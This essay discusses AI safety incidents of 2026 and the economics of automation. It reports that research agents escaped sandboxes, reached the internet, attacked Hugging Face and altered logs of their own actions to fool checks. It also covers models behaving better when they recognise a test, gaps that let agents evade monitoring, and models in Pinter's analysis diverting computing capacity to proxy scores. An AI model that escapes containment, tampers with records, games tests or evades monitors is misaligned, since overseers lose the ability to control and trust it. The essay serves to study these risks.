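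In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

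OpenAI responded faster in September than in July. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and counting back 11 days from 1 October gives the same date, so OpenAI seems to have paused training within about a day. But its models had escaped again after two months of repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood announced that an earlier review had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified this.

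Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It may have fixed the fault within weeks or accepted more of the risk. Outsiders could tell which if the company published results for both models on the same test.

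Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first sign of a breach. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it said it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

All these corrections were fairly easy to make in one respect. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the company could shut it down without cutting off any customers. If the same model had been scheduling a country's hospitals, five days might not have been enough to find a replacement.

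### Systems that recognize a test

A developer can't judge a correction by test results if the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception, and its rate of hidden actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models often noted in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced hidden actions. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear outside a test.

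Some arithmetic shows how large the error could be. If a system misbehaves only when it does not recognize a test, then

measured rate = real rate × share of tests it fails to recognize

Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 10% of real cases but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would measure a misbehavior rate of 2%. If training then taught it to recognize 98% of tests and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall to 0.2%. The developer would report a tenfold improvement, although the system would still misbehave in 10% of real cases.

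Mythos 5 had the opposite problem. It mistook a real situation for a test and did more harm as a result, because a simulated break-in hurts nobody. Believing that it is being tested can therefore make a model too cautious in a test of honesty and too reckless in a test of hacking. Developers could make this less likely by training models to act as if the consequences were real whenever they are unsure whether a situation is a test.

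Reading a system's reasoning partly solves the problem, as long as the reasoning remains honest. The agents at OpenAI went to great lengths to alter the record of their actions, and METR found at least small alterations in about 7% of the records it examined. But the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. METR suggests that they may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what its models write in their reasoning. If developers began to punish suspicious thoughts, models might learn to hide them.

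### Whether companies would accept a costly pause

The pauses so far have been short. An 11-day pause is a tenth of METR's latest doubling time for task length (3.6 months), so a rival that kept going would increase the length of the tasks its AI can complete by about 7% (2^0.1 = 1.07). During a six-month pause, that length would more than triple (2^1.67 = 3.2). These estimates assume that a pause stops all progress at the company that pauses, which it doesn't, but the difference between them shows why a company might accept an 11-day pause and refuse a six-month one.

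Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) and other news reports, the new version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may only be admitting what any company would do under pressure, but a promise to pause only when ahead would still be little help in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

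Governments could reduce the disadvantage by requiring every company to stop in the same circumstances. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September does not require this. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could still find a fault that a company had missed, as METR and Redwood did, and make it embarrassing to ignore.

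### Two readings of the record

On a reassuring reading, 2026 went much as Garfinkel expected. Agents that were still clumsy caused an alarming but limited incident, wrote down nearly all their thinking, and gave their developers a strong reason to improve. One of the Hugging Face staff who investigated the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. OpenAI also found that giving models the instructions and software that come with its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700, and so few agents might never have found one another.

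The same facts also support an alarming reading. One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and said that it might be the last. On this view, people were lucky that the agents were so numerous and open. Later systems could be better at avoiding attention, and would have access to published accounts of how people caught earlier ones. OpenAI had also chosen to run its models without the safeguards that now look effective, and a developer that wants to measure a new model's full abilities will have reason to do the same.

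The existing investigations can't settle the matter, partly because their scope was limited. OpenAI set the dates for METR's inquiry, and the two organizations agreed on its questions. Those questions did not cover how the agents learned to behave this way or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. In late July, before the inquiry began, METR had proposed that investigators answer both questions after any serious incident and check whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause, according to The Decoder. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

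Some results would favour the reassuring reading. Developers could give successive models the same impossible tasks, without safeguards and in settings realistic enough that the models could not tell they were being tested. If each model cheated less and more of them stopped to tell a person about the problem, the corrections would be changing the models themselves. The reassuring reading would also gain support if developers could trace the cheating to particular parts of training, change those parts, and then find that the models no longer cheated on unfamiliar tasks either.

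Who discovers the next incidents, and how quickly, also matters. In 2026 Hugging Face discovered one break-in itself, and Anthropic found three more only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. It would be progress if developers' own monitors began to catch most incidents within hours, before anyone outside was harmed, and a bad sign if outsiders kept finding incidents that were months old.

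Evidence that agents hid their actions from people would most clearly support the alarming reading. METR found many attempts to fool automated checks but only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid human detection. It warned that its methods could have missed more serious cases. Agents that kept their plans out of their written reasoning, or behaved well only while monitored, would undermine the methods people used to notice the failures of 2026.

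## Whether markets would protect people whose work is no longer needed

AI systems with thoroughly corrected goals could still put nearly everyone out of work. Barnett, like Salib and Goldstein, hopes that people and AI systems with different goals will stay at peace because both gain from trade. But most people own little land or capital and have mainly their work to sell, so this hope depends on how much that work would still be worth.

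### Why a better worker might hire a worse one

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which means giving up less of other goods to make something than others would. Suppose an AI system can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B in an hour, and a person can make 1 unit of either. The system is better at making both, but it gives up 10 A for each B it makes, while the person gives up only 1 A. If they trade at 5 A per B, the person can spend an hour making a B and trade it for 5 A, instead of making 1 A. The system gets the B for 5 A instead of 10.

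The same numbers limit what the person can earn. The system can make a B in six minutes, so it will never give more than 10 A for one, which is what it could make in that time. However well she bargains, she can earn no more for an hour's work than the system makes in six minutes. If the system learned to make 100 B an hour, it would give up only 1 A for each B it made, and neither side would gain from trading.

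In an example from Salib and Goldstein, Alice, a tax lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost billings. An AI system can copy itself, so it would probably run short of chips or electricity rather than time. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any technician, but steering robots would use computing power that could go to finding primes. It might therefore hire people to maintain the servers and pay them with, say, the formula for a vaccine.

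An AI system able to replace human workers would keep hiring them only if it were short of something that people don't use up by working, and had very valuable uses for more of it. People don't consume chips, so a system short of chips might keep hiring people however intelligent it becomes. But people do need energy. A system short of energy would do better to maintain its servers itself, seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it.

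It therefore matters which shortage lasts. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) expect chips and the equipment for making them to be scarce in the short term, but factories can produce more of both. They think the ultimate shortage, in the longer term, may be of matter or energy. If so, AI systems would lose their reason to hire people once chips and chipmaking equipment were plentiful, while still competing with people for matter and energy.

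People might also remain better than AI at some jobs for longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein suggest that robots could be worse than human hands at delicate work, that training data may be hard to get in some fields, and that AI systems trained on human writing might prefer that people do certain things. They don't expect these advantages to last forever, and most would already be gone if AI had replaced workers across a broad range of jobs.

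They also point out that sectors which depend on slow human work can grow as a share of the economy when everything else becomes cheap, which economists call the Baumol effect. Agriculture and manufacturing shrank as a share of GDP in the twentieth century because they became so efficient. Nursing could similarly take up a larger share of spending if patients still wanted human nurses and could afford them.

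People could also work for one another instead of relying on AI systems as employers. If an hour of AI time were too valuable to spend on haircuts, people would go to a human barber, who could spend his earnings at a bakery run by people. But the barber and the baker would still have to compete with AI-run firms for land and energy.

### The ceiling on wages

An employer who can get a task done by AI for $2 an hour won't pay a person more than $2 an hour to do it just as well. If that cost halves every year, after five years a person can earn at most about 6 cents an hour. If a loaf of bread still costs $3, she has to work 48 hours to buy one, compared with an hour and a half at the start.

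The price of goods that AI makes would fall along with the cost of AI, so an hour's wages might buy as much software or design work as before. But food, land and anything else that AI can't make much cheaper might become harder to afford.

Comparative advantage does not remove this ceiling, but it could keep it from falling. The ceiling has two parts:

highest wage = computing power needed for an hour of the work × price of that computing power

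Better software reduces the computing power needed, but the price of computing power could rise if AI systems find ever more valuable uses for it. If the amount needed fell to one thirty-second over five years while the price rose 32-fold, the ceiling would still be $2. The prime-number example relies on such a price rise, which might not last. Korinek and Suh argue that scarce computing equipment can earn very high returns for a while, but that those returns attract investment until the equipment earns no more than other machinery.

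In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In his model, the economy eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, without which growth would slow, but may leave people some "supplementary" work that growth doesn't require. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

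Fortune (2026) presents this as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo himself calls it an "intriguing possibility". Either way, having a job would not give workers much bargaining power, since they would keep it only because computers were more useful for other work.

Workers' share of income could fall to almost nothing without a pay cut, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world's workers together produce as much as 100 units of computing power, and the economy starts with 100 such units. Workers earn half of all income. If computing power then doubles every year for ten years and everyone's pay stays the same, workers will earn about 0.1% of all income. Nearly all the rest will go to whoever owns the computers.

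The result depends on unlimited growth. In the model in Restrepo's slides for the paper, people and computers do all the work, and doubling every kind of work doubles output, so the economy never runs short of land or minerals. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, say his predictions are about a world with "abundant computing resources". We can therefore learn little from them about how workers would fare before computing became abundant, or whether a steady wage would still pay the rent if land became scarce.

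### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh model the path to full automation. They divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that amount rises over time. The tasks complement one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so having more machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But automation also leaves the same number of workers competing for fewer tasks. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger.

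Workers lose their advantage at a definite point:

share of tasks that machines can do = machinery ÷ (machinery + labour)

With ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, once machines can do more than 10/11 (91%) of tasks, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of machinery. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%, even though people would still be essential for the remaining 9%. Years of rising pay would therefore not show that workers were safe.

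In Korinek and Suh's model, the point at which workers lose their advantage doesn't depend on how strongly tasks complement one another, so it could arrive even after machines had raised wages for two centuries. This weakens an argument that Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote, which is that labour's share of income has not fallen greatly over the long run, suggesting that workers and machines complement each other.

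If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, wage growth depends on the speed of automation. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks a year, and wages grow by about 2% a year. The other rows below show the results of their long-run formulas at faster rates of automation.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth |
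|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| 20% | 0% | 18% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9% a year. Above 18%, wages fall to the level of machine earnings and stay there. These limits depend on values chosen for illustration. For example, output can grow by 18% a year because they assume that machinery that no longer needs workers produces half its own value every year.

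If machines eventually learn every task, wages collapse however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh simulate this over 20 years and over five, the range AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the five-year version, the collapse comes after about three years. With their parameter values, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.40 units of output to 0.5, while output goes on to double about every four years. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the same scenarios, stresses that wages may also fall if automation is never complete but happens too fast. In one such scenario, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough investment has made workers scarce again. People without savings would need help to get through those years.

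Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to the model makes the outlook for workers worse. If 10% of income goes to that resource, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and workers lose their advantage after 25. In a separate extension, where research is automated, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again, although labour's share still declines. Taken literally, this extension gives infinite output within a finite time. Korinek and Suh think fixed resources would eventually slow growth, but they don't have a model that combines the two effects, so it remains unclear which would be stronger.

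Governments could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might choose to keep human, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. In one simulation, a planner starts slowing automation in the fourteenth year, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up nearly all of what it could have produced.

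### Whether prices would keep AI systems working for their owners

Markets might also protect people by making bad goals expensive. A firm loses income when its AI system spends computing power on something useless. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines how much restraint this provides. (He works at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, but the views are his own.)

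In his model, a firm's owner installs a fixed amount of computing capacity, and an AI agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. A coding agent, for example, might put effort into passing performance tests without delivering working software. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task, a proxy the owner doesn't care about. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent divides the capacity. The owner then hires workers to use alongside the capacity the agent leaves for useful work.

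An agent that diverts some capacity will do so up to the point where

m(X) × Πₐ = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)

The left side is what the agent gives up by diverting one more unit of capacity. Πₐ is the extra profit the unit would have earned in useful work. m(X) is the fraction of that profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits every firm, and X is the total capacity that agents across the economy divert. The right side is what the agent gains. ψ is the weight it gives to its score, b is the capacity it already diverts, and b₀ controls how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding. If the agent would lose more than it gained by diverting even the first unit, it diverts nothing, so an agent with a misaligned goal may never act on it.

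Falling wages restrain the diversion of AI capacity from useful work. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable (Πₐ rises), which gives agents a reason to put some capacity back into useful work.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. Diversion at one firm can harm others, and Pinter cites the Hugging Face attack as an example. In the model, more diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Firms then expect to keep less of their profit, so m(X) falls, but the score is worth as much to the agent as before. Useful work becomes less attractive, so agents divert even more.

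The two forces can balance at more than one level. Pinter gives an example in which the disaster would destroy 99% of output. The table shows two of its outcomes, with each side's values calculated from his equations.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Fraction of profit firms expect to keep, m(X) | 0.86 | 0.023 |
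| Extra profit from one more useful unit, Πₐ | 0.205 | 1.05 |
| Each side of the condition | 0.18 | 0.024 |

The agents have the same goals and abilities in both columns. They behave differently because they expect different things of one another. In the high-diversion economy, useful capacity is so scarce that another unit would earn about five times as much, but almost none of that profit is likely to survive. (There is also a balance at 35%, but small errors in what agents expect would move the economy away from it.)

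Small differences in goals can matter a lot here. If the agents gave their score about 18% more weight, the low-diversion outcome would no longer exist. This change is much smaller than omitting something people value from a proxy, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

Owners may also install too much AI, because each one considers what its own agent will waste but ignores the risk this creates for everyone else. In Pinter's basic model, with low diversion, people would be better off if owners made a small coordinated cut in AI capacity, or moved some spending from capacity to checks that make it harder for agents to earn credit for useless work. The case for a general cut is weaker when there are several industries. In one example with two industries, expanding AI in one reduces total diversion, because it makes the other's product scarcer and more profitable to make.

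Pinter's reassuring estimates of how serious the problem is come from AI models' answers rather than measurements. He asked four models, three times each, for plausible values for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a yearly chance of a common disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. Each set of central answers gives only one outcome, with low diversion, but Pinter says this is largely because the models had supplied low figures for what agents would divert without shared risk. Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The models could also share the faults they were assessing.

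### What restraint would remain without workers

Firms in Pinter's model still need human labour, and people own all the firms. If AI replaced workers across the economy, the first condition would no longer hold, and the second might not either. In one version of the model, Pinter takes a small step in this direction by lowering the share of tasks that require people from 65% to 55%. Output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%, but diversion also falls, from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity. Wages restrain the agents less than before, but useful work is more profitable because AI can do more of it.

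He doesn't extend his analysis to an economy that hardly needs workers, but his equations allow some inferences. If agents cut useful capacity by 10%, the return on the remaining capacity rises by about 7% when people do 65% of the tasks, and by about 6% when they do 55%. With the same values, labour would no longer be scarce once fewer than about half of tasks required people. As in Korinek and Suh's model, people would then have to compete with AI for the same tasks. Wages would stop responding to diversion and so would no longer limit it, even though everyone might still have a job.

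Even then, agents might not divert much, about 5% of capacity in this example, because each diverted unit would still reduce the firm's profit. But that restraint would depend entirely on how much the agents themselves valued profit. Land or electricity prices might take over part of the role of wages. If diversion reduced firms' demand for electricity, its price could fall and make useful work more profitable. Pinter doesn't test this, and the effect would depend on how much electricity the unauthorised tasks used.

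The number of independent agents could also matter. Pinter considers a single controller that directs the AI at many firms, as might happen if they all used one provider. The controller has a reason to divert more, because doing so lowers the wages its firms pay, but also a reason to divert less, because a disaster would hit all of them. Without workers, only the reason to divert less would remain in his equation. This result offers limited reassurance because the model gives the controller no way to seize anything and assumes that it cares about its firms' profits.

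Profit is also a poor measure of whether people's needs are met. It matters to people in Pinter's model because they receive all of it, along with all the wages. If AI systems or a few wealthy people owned the firms, an agent could divert nothing from profit and still do little for everyone else.
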